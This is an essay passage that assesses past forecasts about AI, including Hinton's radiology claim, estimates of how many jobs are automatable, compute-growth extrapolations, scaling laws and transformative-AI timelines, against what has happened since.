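| Brooks: not in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Open | 15 metropolitan areas so far |

The panel's longer forecast also remains open. The panel expected AI to have transformed city transport by 2030, making traffic jams and parking problems "obsolete". Traffic jams seem unlikely to disappear in the four years left.

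### Radiologists

The best-known missed deadline in medicine is for radiology, and it came from Geoffrey Hinton, an eminent AI researcher whose students had built the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

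This forecast about capability came with advice on workforce policy. Radiologists in the United States train for at least five years after medical school, so if hospitals had followed the advice at once, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in about 2021.

Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor who had advised the Obama White House on health reform, soon supported the idea. In *The End of Radiology?* (2016), written for the journal of the American College of Radiology, he and Katie Chockley listed machine learning among three threats to the profession and thought it could end radiology as a thriving specialty.

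The profession is thriving. In September 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies, even though regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. The Mayo Clinic, which uses many of them, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the same newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

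His claim about capability has some support. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, whose first results appeared in 2023, software sorted the scans of about 40,000 women by risk and marked suspicious areas. Most scans then needed one radiologist instead of the usual two. The radiologists found at least as many cancers as in the comparison group, with 44% less reading. The software therefore replaced some of the screening work, though a radiologist still looked at every scan.

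Scores like these were not enough for software to replace radiologists. A tool that finds lung nodules or breast tumours does one task, while a radiologist may have to notice anything wrong with a patient, including things nobody asked about. Scores also fell when the setting changed. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that it often did worse on images from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helped it guess the diagnosis because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others. A test on images from the same hospitals would have overstated how well it detected pneumonia.

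Somebody also has to be responsible for a missed cancer, and regulators cleared most of the tools as aids to a doctor. Mousa cites a study in which reading scans took up only 36% of radiologists' time. They spent the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

If AI halves the time a radiologist spends reading a scan and everything else takes as long as before, the total time per scan falls by 18%. Hospitals would then need the same number of radiologists if they ordered 22% more scans (1/0.82). An increase of that size over a decade is quite plausible, because populations are ageing and doctors tend to order more scans when the results come back faster. Hinton's advice would have been bad for hospitals even if image analysis had improved exactly when he forecast.

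## Claims built from lists of tasks and skills

Hinton's advice on radiologists went wrong partly because reading scans is only some of their work. Many economists and consultants who wrote about automation in these years took into account that a job consists of many tasks. They listed the tasks in each occupation, or the skills it needs, judged which ones a machine could handle, and added up the results across the workforce.

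Estimates of the share of jobs under threat depend heavily on how tasks are added up. Suppose 100 clerks each spend 60% of their time on tasks that a machine could do. Counted by hours, 60% of their work is automatable. If a job counts only when a machine can do all of it, the figure is zero, and if a job counts as "at risk" once a machine can do more than half of it, the figure is 100%. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the share of jobs under threat.

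### Where the 47% came from

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Many policy reports took their numbers from this study, which had more than 4,100 citations on Google Scholar by August 2019. By then, other researchers had applied its probabilities to Australia, Germany, Japan and 40 developing countries.

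Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes hundreds of occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require. They worked in four steps:

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt surest about, and 37 got a 1.
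2. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to represent three "bottlenecks", meaning kinds of work they expected to be hard to automate. These were perception and manipulation (such as manual dexterity), creative intelligence (such as originality) and social intelligence (such as persuasion).
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learned from the 70 examples how the ratings went with the labels. It gives each occupation a score f and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−f)).
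4. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had data, and counted every worker in an occupation above 70% as high risk.

That put 47% of workers at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

Their classifier was a Gaussian process, which gives similar scores to occupations with similar ratings and can account for cases where one rating matters only when another is high. They repeatedly trained it on half of the 70 occupations and tested it on the rest. It scored an occupation labelled 1 higher than one labelled 0 about 89% of the time.

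Frey and Osborne considered the classifier accurate, but its accuracy only measured how well it reproduced the opinions of the people who labelled the occupations. If those people misjudged accountants, a classifier that reproduced their opinions perfectly would also misjudge similar occupations such as bookkeepers.

The 47% is a claim about capability. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, since this would depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance.

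### What the critics found

Coelli and Borland (2019) wrote the most thorough critique, *Behind the headline number*. They first objected that the Oxford group had hand-labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although O\*NET lists tasks for them such as interviewing staff and designing record systems. The group had also assumed that plenty of data would be available, but Coelli and Borland point out that collecting the data is often part of the job.

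The cut-off of 70% was arbitrary too. Coelli and Borland got 64% of jobs at high risk with a cut-off of 50%, and 31% with a cut-off of 90%. The Oxford group labelled delivery drivers automatable, but the classifier gave them 69%, so none of the roughly 800,000 Americans in that job counted towards the 47%.

The classifier sometimes contradicted the labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* notes that the group had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne saw such cases as the classifier correcting human mistakes. That is hard to accept, since they had chosen the 70 occupations because they were confident about how to label them.

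A more serious problem is that Frey and Osborne's classifier didn't reflect the bottlenecks they had identified. They argued that robots were poor at handling irregular objects and finding their way around cluttered homes, and that these problems were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two. This has held up well. But on O\*NET's scale, high-risk occupations had an average manual dexterity rating of 36, compared with 22 for low-risk ones. Coelli and Borland traced this to the labels assigned by hand, which had no clear relation to dexterity, so the classifier had no good way to learn that jobs requiring dexterity are harder to automate. It gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of automation, manicurists 95% and roofers 90%.

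The classifier relied on how much creative and social intelligence a job required, two areas where AI has since made some of its most surprising progress. It gave mathematicians a 5% chance of automation, and writers and software developers about 4%. Frey and Osborne noted that programs could not pass for human in a typed conversation. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego found that judges in five-minute text chats picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a persona.

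Mathematicians and writers still have jobs, so the low probabilities of automation given for their occupations may yet prove right. The claim about skills, that creative and social work would be the last to be automated, underestimated the pace of progress.

Coelli and Borland also compared the probabilities with American employment from 2013 to 2018. Jobs in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7% and jobs in the others by about 11%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A simpler method from 2003, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual, did better. Routine office and sales jobs grew by only about 1%, while the other groups grew by 11 or 12%. Once Coelli and Borland took these categories into account, Frey and Osborne's probabilities added nothing useful. Five years is a short test of a forecast for ten or twenty years, but the probabilities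 should have done better than the older method.

### From 47% to 9%

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published a much lower estimate than Frey and Osborne's, 9% of American jobs, through the OECD. They argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, so they used a survey in which workers described their own. Policy writers often quote the 9% figure as the correction to Frey and Osborne.

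The correction is weaker than it looks because Coelli and Borland found that most of the gap came from the survey's coarse categories, which put all workers into 39 broad groups. If a group contains one occupation with a 95% automation risk and another of the same size with a 20% risk, the group's average is about 58%. That is below the cut-off, so the first occupation is no longer counted.

PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, applied its own statistical method to similar survey data and estimated that 38% of American jobs were at risk of automation by the early 2030s, compared with 35% in Germany, 30% in Britain and 21% in Japan. In finance, it estimated that 61% of American jobs and 32% of British ones were at risk, because it judged that Americans in the industry did more routine retail work. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will US workers lose jobs to robots?* contrasted the 38%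 figure with Mnuchin's remark the same week that AI was 50 or 100 more years away from displacing workers.

A reader in 2017 could therefore choose between estimates of 9%, 38% and 47% for the same country. The three teams made nearly the same assumptions about what machines could do, since the two later estimates built on Frey and Osborne's work, but they used different methods to turn those assumptions into a percentage.

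PwC's deadline is about 2032 and Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends in 2033, so both claims are still open. If "at risk" means that a machine could do the whole job, both look too fast for physical work, because no machine is close to replacing most cooks or roofers. If it means only that a job might change, almost any outcome would fit the claims.

### The White House and low-paid workers

Barack Obama's economists used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to ask who would be hit. In the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), published that December, the Council of Economic Advisers sorted occupations by hourly pay:

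| Median hourly wage | Figure given for automation |
|---|---|
| Less than $20 | 83% |
| $20 to $40 | 31% |
| More than $40 | 4% |

It isn't clear what the percentages measure. The text and the chart's title describe them as the share of jobs under pressure, but the axis label describes them as the median probability of automation. These can be quite different. If three occupations of equal size have probabilities of 10%, 83% and 95%, the median is 83% but only two thirds of the jobs are above Frey and Osborne's cut-off. The same figures had already appeared in an official report in February. The Washington Examiner (2016) told its readers then that low-wage workers had an "83 percent chance" of losing their jobs to robots, although Frey and Osborne had not estimated anyone's chance of losing a job.

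The economists backed up the pattern with figures from the 9% study, in which 44% of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of workers with a bachelor's degree. They concluded that automation would keep reducing demand for less educated workers. They reasoned that AI could find patterns and make predictions, but it "still cannot replicate social or general intelligence, creativity, or human judgment", which well-paid jobs tend to need.

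That was a fair description of AI in 2016 but a poor guide to the next ten years, because the abilities on that list improved much faster than robots' dexterity. The economists mentioned that limited dexterity would protect some manual jobs, but the classifier that produced their table did not account for this.

However, the report was right about the order in which automation would affect drivers and housecleaners. It predicted that drivers would probably be affected first, because driving to a fixed destination is a more clearly specified task than "clean the house". Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, while robots that clean whole homes are still in trials.

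The economists also estimated that driverless vehicles threatened 2.2 to 3.1 million of 3.7 million driving jobs. For this estimate, they considered the other tasks in each job. They thought 80 to 100% of heavy lorry drivers could be replaced, but only 30 to 40% of school bus drivers, who also look after the children. They warned that the change might take "years or decades", so the estimate can't be scored as a forecast of job losses.

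Shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6% of American jobs every three months, and other businesses create slightly more. If 47% of jobs disappeared evenly over 20 years, that would be about 0.6% every three months, a tenth of the normal rate. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a cook who loses a job can normally look for work in another kitchen, but not if the occupation itself has disappeared.

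In a summary published the same day, the White House said it was "not possible to make specific predictions", and then named drivers and cashiers as likely to be affected. It recommended preparing for a range of outcomes across the whole economy, which was better advice than the wage table alone would suggest.

### What the patents suggested

Three years later, Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?* found that better-paid and better-educated workers would be the most exposed. Earlier that year, they had published a report that used a different measure, based on McKinsey's expert forecasts, and concluded that "the vulnerable will be the most vulnerable".

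The new measure came from Michael Webb, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He collected 16,400 AI patents and used software to extract verb-noun pairs from their titles, such as "diagnose disease" or "recognize aircraft". He then looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. A doctor's tasks include interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition, so doctors count as exposed. An occupation's score depends on how often its pairs occur in the patents and how important the matching tasks are to the job.

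In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) did the same for other technologies and found that low-wage jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to ordinary software, and high-wage jobs to AI. These differences explain much of the disagreement with the White House, which presented Frey and Osborne's probabilities as a forecast about AI. Frey and Osborne had considered all computer-controlled equipment together, so their probabilities mixed the effects of robots and software with those of AI.

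The two measures rank some occupations very differently. In the table, exposure is in standard deviations above or below the average job.

| Occupation | Average pay, 2017 | Chance of automation (Frey and Osborne) | AI exposure (Muro and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales managers | $135,090 | 1% | +2.77 |
| Computer programmers | $85,180 | 48% | +1.96 |
| Market research analysts | $70,620 | 61% | +3.03 |
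| Registered nurses | $72,180 | 1% | +0.44 |
| Welders | $43,410 | 94% | −0.35 |
| Restaurant cooks | $25,430 | 96% | −1.37 |

Brookings' *Automation and AI sound similar, but may have vastly different impacts*, a follow-up the next year, describes journalists and even experts as perplexed by the result, having heard for years that machines would take blue-collar jobs.

Brookings' *What jobs are affected by AI* also overstated the difference in exposure between education groups. It said that people with bachelor's degrees would be "more than five times as exposed" as those with only a high-school education, based on scores of 0.21 and 0.04. Zero on this scale means average exposure, so dividing one score by another is meaningless, just as 10°C is not twice as hot as 5°C. The gap between the two groups was 0.17 of a standard deviation, which is small.

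Predictions of exposure are also hard to test. Muro and colleagues wrote that exposure meant some kind of impact, "whether positive or negative", so neither a boom nor a collapse in programmers' jobs would count against them. The best available check is which workers' tasks people use AI for. In February 2025 Anthropic matched conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. Computing and mathematical work accounted for 37% of the conversations, and use was highest in fairly well-paid occupations and lower among the lowest and highest paid. Muro and colleagues were right about who would encounter AI first. They had predicted nearly the same pattern, with exposure highest around the 90th percentile of pay and lower for chief executives.

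Their reasoning was only partly right, because the most common verbs in Webb's patents were "recognize", "predict" and "detect", which describe the AI of the 2010s. Language models mostly write, and the patents contained little about writing. As a result, web developers scored slightly below average on his measure, just before AI became very good at writing code. The measure seems to have identified the right group of workers largely because analysts and managers do a lot of both predicting and writing.

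Liu (2025) improves the technique by using a language model's numerical representation of each text to compare patents with tasks by meaning instead of shared words. This helps when an inventor and a job description use different terms for the same work, but the method still can't identify an ability that nobody has patented yet.

### McKinsey's dates

Most of these studies gave no dates for particular skills. In 2017, however, the McKinsey Global Institute divided human work into 18 capabilities, such as understanding language and moving around, and estimated when technology would match the median person at each.

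McKinsey revised the dates in 2023, after ChatGPT. McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?* shows how far its middle estimates moved:

| Capability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Verdict on the 2017 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | About 2055 | About 2025 | Too slow |
| Creativity | About 2048 | About 2023 | Too slow on most readings |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | About 2043 | About 2023 | Too slow |
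| Coordination with multiple agents | About 2045 | About 2035 | Open |

McKinsey's revision of its language forecast is sometimes quoted as a move from 2027 to 2023, the earliest dates in its ranges. Those dates make the original forecast look much better than the middle estimate does. A planner who read the whole range in 2017 would have known that 2027 was possible, but would reasonably have prepared for a later date.

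The 2023 dates deserve less credit than they might seem to. When McKinsey wrote in 2023 that creativity would reach the median human level in about 2023, it was describing what had just happened. The date for language understanding was a forecast, though only a short time ahead, and it was right.

A mistake about one skill can distort a forecast for the whole economy, even one built from hundreds of occupations. The errors don't cancel out when hundreds of those occupations require the same skill. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* reports that activities taking up 25% of all working time require an understanding of natural language. A 30-year error about that skill therefore delayed the expected automation of a quarter of all work.

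McKinsey's estimate of how much work could be automated changed less than its estimate of when. The 2023 study used the same method as the 2017 one and covered 850 occupations in 47 countries. In an interview about it, a McKinsey researcher put the automatable share of working time at 60 to 70%, up from about half in 2017. But McKinsey now expected different work to be affected, with the largest effect on highly paid, highly educated knowledge workers. The total was a better guide than the breakdown, as it was in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

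### The OECD's reading and arithmetic tests

"Creativity" is hard to score because nobody knows exactly how creative the median person is. Stuart Elliott's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (OECD, 2017) avoided this problem by using an existing OECD test of everyday literacy, numeracy and computer use, which adults take in many countries. Elliott asked 11 computer scientists to judge whether the technology of 2016 could answer the test's questions. Some of them also gave ratings for 2026.

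The experts thought that computers could already answer about 55% of the literacy questions. Elliott compared their ratings with how people used these skills at work and concluded that only 13% of workers used them every day at a level clearly above that of computers.

The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, again with 11 experts. The literacy figure rose to about 80%. The numeracy figure was about two thirds, which the OECD judged to be little changed since 2016. The experts had trouble rating numeracy. Some imagined a separate program for each kind of question and others imagined a single system for all of them, so the OECD clarified the instructions and brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning.

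Before ChatGPT existed, the 2021 experts expected, on average, that AI would be able to do all of both tests by 2026. The forecast was good and, if anything, slightly too slow, since models that can solve competition mathematics have little trouble calculating a supermarket discount. By a strict standard, it might fall short on questions that depend on a chart or picture, because Kelly and colleagues found this year that leading models still make mistakes on simple images.

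The OECD experts predicted progress in language much better than McKinsey had four years earlier, partly because they forecast five years ahead instead of several decades and could look at more recent systems. Their question was also clearer, since it is easier to say whether a program could find the return date in a library notice than to say when it will "understand language".

The tests were a poor guide to jobs, because people are paid to do things with what they read. If the 2016 ratings were right, most workers either did not use the tested skills daily or used them at a level that computers could nearly match, yet American employment kept growing for years.

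### What has happened to jobs

Economists mostly agree with Todd that AI has had no large effect on total employment so far. They disagree about whether it has already hurt particular groups, especially young people in occupations exposed to AI.

The case that AI has reduced employment comes mainly from an August 2025 analysis by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, who used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. The Stanford team suggested that AI replaces the textbook knowledge new graduates bring but is worse at replacing experience.

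Others doubt that AI was the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies ended a hiring spree, and these changes would also have hit young programmers hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm, where a general hiring freeze should affect jobs exposed to AI and other jobs alike. That answers much of the objection, but a firm cutting costs may still cut junior programmers before junior accountants for reasons unrelated to AI.

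Two other studies from 2025 found very little effect on workers. The Budget Lab at Yale saw no clear disruption in how quickly Americans moved between occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay records. Many of the workers used chatbots, but the effect on their earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

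These results don't necessarily conflict with the Stanford result. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 2% of all employment, a 13% fall among them would be about a quarter of one per cent of all jobs, far too little to show up in a national total. Denmark is also a small country with different employment rules, and the survey covered people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss graduates who had not found work.

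*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the small totals. It studies AI in American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before language models. Demand fell for occupations whose tasks were heavily exposed on average. But where exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, workers shifted their time to the others, and firms that used AI became more productive and hired more people overall. These effects largely cancelled out. The same thing happened in radiology, and it is why the share of automatable tasks predicts job losses so poorly.

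Technology can harm workers even when it has little effect on the number of jobs. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used American administrative data to follow workers exposed to labour-saving technology of all kinds, not just AI. The exposed workers' earnings fell in both blue-collar and white-collar jobs.

The White House's prediction about low-paid workers has fared badly so far. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that pay at the bottom rose so quickly after the pandemic that it reversed about a third of the growth in American wage inequality since 1980. A shortage of workers, which the economists of 2016 could not have foreseen, caused the rise. Automation may still have affected low pay, but any effect was too weak to stop wages rising. If the Stanford team is right about who is losing work, many of the first people affected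 are recent graduates, but in the figures the White House published, only 1% of workers with a bachelor's degree held highly automatable jobs.

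## Claims that extrapolated computing power and model size

The automation studies assessed human work skill by skill, and most were wrong about how soon machines would handle language. A smaller group of forecasters instead measured how much computation developers used to train the largest AI systems. They found that it was growing very fast and assumed that AI would become more capable as the growth continued. This let them make claims about AI several years ahead without knowing how anyone would build it.

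The method can fail in two ways. The growth may stop, or it may continue and buy very little.

### A 300,000-fold increase

The best-known measurement, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (16 May 2018), reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, roughly the rate for computer chips under Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

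OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion arithmetic operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was at the low end, with 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI estimated this by multiplying the top speed of the network's two graphics cards by its five or six days of training, and assuming that the cards achieved a third of that speed. Counting the network's arithmetic directly gave 0.0054, so the method seems sound. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo that learned Go by playing against itself, was at the high end, with about 1,860.

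OpenAI expected cost and physical limits to end the trend eventually, but thought it would "be a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term. It also urged policymakers to start addressing safety and misuse before much more capable systems arrived.

### The House hearing of June 2018

Six weeks later Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, presented the argument to Congress. The transcript, published as the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is a good record of how the argument compared with the usual view.

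Barbara Comstock, who chaired the session, said at the start that general AI was "decades away". Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, thought it unlikely "for decades if at all". Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had led the creation of ImageNet, gave no date but suggested that AI might still be at a stage like physics before Newton. She thought machines were unlikely to replace nurses and doctors.

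Brockman said that nobody knew whether more computation and somewhat better algorithms would be enough for general AI, but that "we can't confidently rule it out". He was more even-handed in his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, where he called it "unwise to be too confident in either direction". He also rejected the common view of AI as a set of separate tools, because one technique, the neural network, was now behind progress in vision, speech, translation and games.

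Daniel Lipinski, a Democrat from Illinois, asked why Brockman and the GAO disagreed. Brockman pointed to the growth in computation and complained that much of the debate was based on emotion or intuition. Persons replied that many specialists were mildly sceptical about the pace, and that human intelligence was hard to mimic when nobody could define it. That is a reason for uncertainty about the timing, but it doesn't make "decades" a better estimate than "soon".

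Bill Foster, a physicist who had used neural networks in the 1990s, was the member most persuaded. He had recently worked through part of a tutorial on Google's machine learning software. The algorithms were much as he remembered them, but he found the difference in computing power "breathtaking". He predicted "a huge leap forward" even without brilliant new ideas. His forecast had no date, but it was one of the better ones made that morning.

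Brockman also mentioned the first GPT in a single sentence, describing it as a neural network that had learned by reading 7,000 books. He spent longer on a system that played the video game Dota 2, and no member asked about GPT.

It is too early to judge Persons's forecast. Brockman's refusal to rule out general AI can't be scored, since it would have been reasonable whatever happened next. It was still more useful advice than a forecast of "decades", because it came with a measurable reason and a recommendation that governments track AI progress themselves.

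### Who would pay

Brockman's one checkable claim to the committee was that OpenAI expected the growth in computation to continue for another five years with proven hardware.

Two weeks after the hearing, Carey (2018) estimated what that would cost in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting. He put the computing cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The computation in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of a run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. In about four years, one training run would cost $20 billion, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. In five or six years, it would cost $200 billion, or 1% of American GDP, about the share the country had spent on the Manhattan Project.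 Much cheaper specialised chips might extend the trend by three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years, and called Brockman's expectation "bold".

The size of the claim is easy to miss because a doubling time sounds so modest. Five years is 60 months, and 60/3.4 gives 17.65 doublings:

2^17.65 ≈ 205,000

Brockman compared the growth in computing power to a phone battery's life. With the increase since 2012, a battery that used to last a day would last 800 years, and five years later it would last 100 million years. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which multiplies computing power by about 145,000 in five years. Changing the doubling time by three days changes that factor by about 40%, so the exact figure was unreliable.

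The growth fell far short of either figure. The table starts from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and uses Epoch AI's estimates for later systems. xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, though companies now publish little about their newest models.

| System | Date | Computation, as a multiple of AlphaGo Zero's | Multiple if the 3.4-month trend had continued |
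|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2 | 550 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125 | 570,000 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 3,000 | 170 million |

Including AlphaGo Zero makes the extrapolation's failure look worse than it was. Epoch AI treats the system as an outlier because most of its computation went into simulating games and it was far larger than other systems of its time. But even without it, Epoch AI finds that growth at the frontier slows around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, it grows about 3,000-fold in five years, roughly a seventieth of the extrapolated 205,000-fold.

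Brockman's five-year forecast was therefore too fast. Carey was right that the trend would end, though mostly not because of the limits he calculated. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the most expensive publicly announced run up to then, GPT-4, had cost $40 million in hardware and energy, one five-hundredth of the $20 billion that Carey thought a large company could spend. He had presented his dates as upper bounds, so the trend's earlier end doesn't contradict him, but his ceiling remains untested.

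Epoch AI tentatively suggests another explanation. Before 2018, researchers used much less computation than they could have, so they could catch up quickly by linking more chips together. After that they needed large purpose-built clusters, which took longer to arrange. Cost may still stop the growth. Epoch AI now warns that spending on AI infrastructure is already near $1 trillion a year, and that the leading laboratories can't keep growing faster than the world's chip supply once they use most of it.

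In his written statement, Brockman also expected the trend to continue, but he did not say for how long. For the next five years, he made the weaker claim that existing technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year", which was right. He also pointed to more than 45 start-ups building AI hardware, though developers went on to train most of the leading models on chips from Nvidia and Google.

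### What more computation buys

Ben Garfinkel raised a different objection on the same blog, arguing in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that OpenAI's figures could just as easily be bad news for AI. If computation had grown much faster than people realised, then each unit of it had produced less progress than they realised. And if such growth could not last, progress would soon slow. He noted that in drug research, people see rapidly rising spending with steady output as a worrying sign.

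Garfinkel's reasoning was sound, because OpenAI's data measured the computing power used to train AI systems and not the systems' capabilities. But his forecast that progress would slow if nothing major changed was wrong. Growth in computing power did slow, yet AI then improved faster than almost anyone had expected. One likely reason is that AlphaGo Zero used an enormous amount of computing power to learn a board game. Developers soon got far more general ability from a similar amount by training GPT-3 on text.

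The missing measurement came in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and recorded how well each predicted text. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. For size, they found:

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. L is the loss, a measure of error. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

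For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, equivalent to giving the right next piece of text a probability of about 10% each time (e^−2.30). For 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, the loss is 1.60 and the probability about 20%. Making the model more than a hundred times larger doubles the typical probability. Each doubling in size reduces the loss by only 5%, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as diminishing returns.

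But the returns diminished predictably. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and saw no sign of the trend bending, although they knew it would have to flatten eventually. A laboratory could now estimate how well a very expensive model would predict text before paying to train it.

The same work helps to explain why falling short of the 2018 trend mattered so little. Loss falls with computation raised to the power 0.05, if developers divide the computation well between model size and data. If that relationship held throughout, the forecast 205,000-fold increase in computation would cut the loss by 46%, and the roughly 3,000-fold increase that developers achieve in five years would cut it by 33%. A forecast that was 70 times too high for computation was therefore much less wrong about the models, so anyone using this method needs the right direction but only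 a very rough rate.

However, an official cannot tell from a lower loss what a model will be able to do. People had to build and try GPT-3 to learn that it could translate from a couple of examples, because nobody could have worked that out from a loss of 1.60.

The advice about size also turned out to be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any extra computation on larger models. With ten times as much computation, developers would make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with the same amount of computation.

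Forecasts of size alone therefore did badly. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters. OpenAI has never published the figure, but outside estimates are usually below 2 trillion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* makes a similar point about Grok 4, which learned from more text than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals.

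The computing power used in the first round of training also explains only part of the progress. According to Epoch AI, larger scale accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade ending in 2024. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning training.

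### Branwen and Cotra in 2020

Two writers went beyond the scaling laws and predicted what models would eventually be able to do as their loss fell. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent researcher, began publishing *The Scaling Hypothesis* in May 2020, when OpenAI described GPT-3. Branwen argued that a network has to learn whatever lies behind text, including facts and reasoning, to predict it really well, so larger networks would keep gaining general abilities without any fundamentally new design. GPT-3 was evidence for this because its abilities had grown with its size and showed no sign of levelling off.

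The claim that larger successors would be much more capable was right. GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3 and could do much more. The stronger claim, that scale is enough for general AI, has no deadline and is harder to judge now that developers also train models with reinforcement learning and connect them to other software. Still, Branwen's reasoning was better than that of almost any expert panel of the period. Branwen looked at how quickly mistakes were disappearing as models grew, while Marcus and Davis, who asked three months later whether GPT-3 was a step toward general AI, looked mainly at the mistakes it still made.

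In a draft report of September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. Her estimates ranged from the computation a brain performs while a child grows up to all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems. She then projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets to estimate when somebody could afford each amount. She weighted the possibilities by how plausible she found them, which gave a median date of about 2050.

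Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, because scaling had continued to work and she had decided that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In late 2023 she gave a median of about 13 years, or about 2036, for AI that could do 99% of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. The forecasts are for different events, so the dates aren't directly comparable, but each revision reflected a view that AI was coming sooner.

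It is too early to judge any of Cotra's dates. AI is already proving famous theorems, so the computation needed for at least some difficult intellectual work seems to have been nearer the bottom of her range than the top. But the economic change she had in mind has not begun to show in GDP. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions, were the most sceptical of that change. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 3.8% chance that world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in at least one year by 2070.

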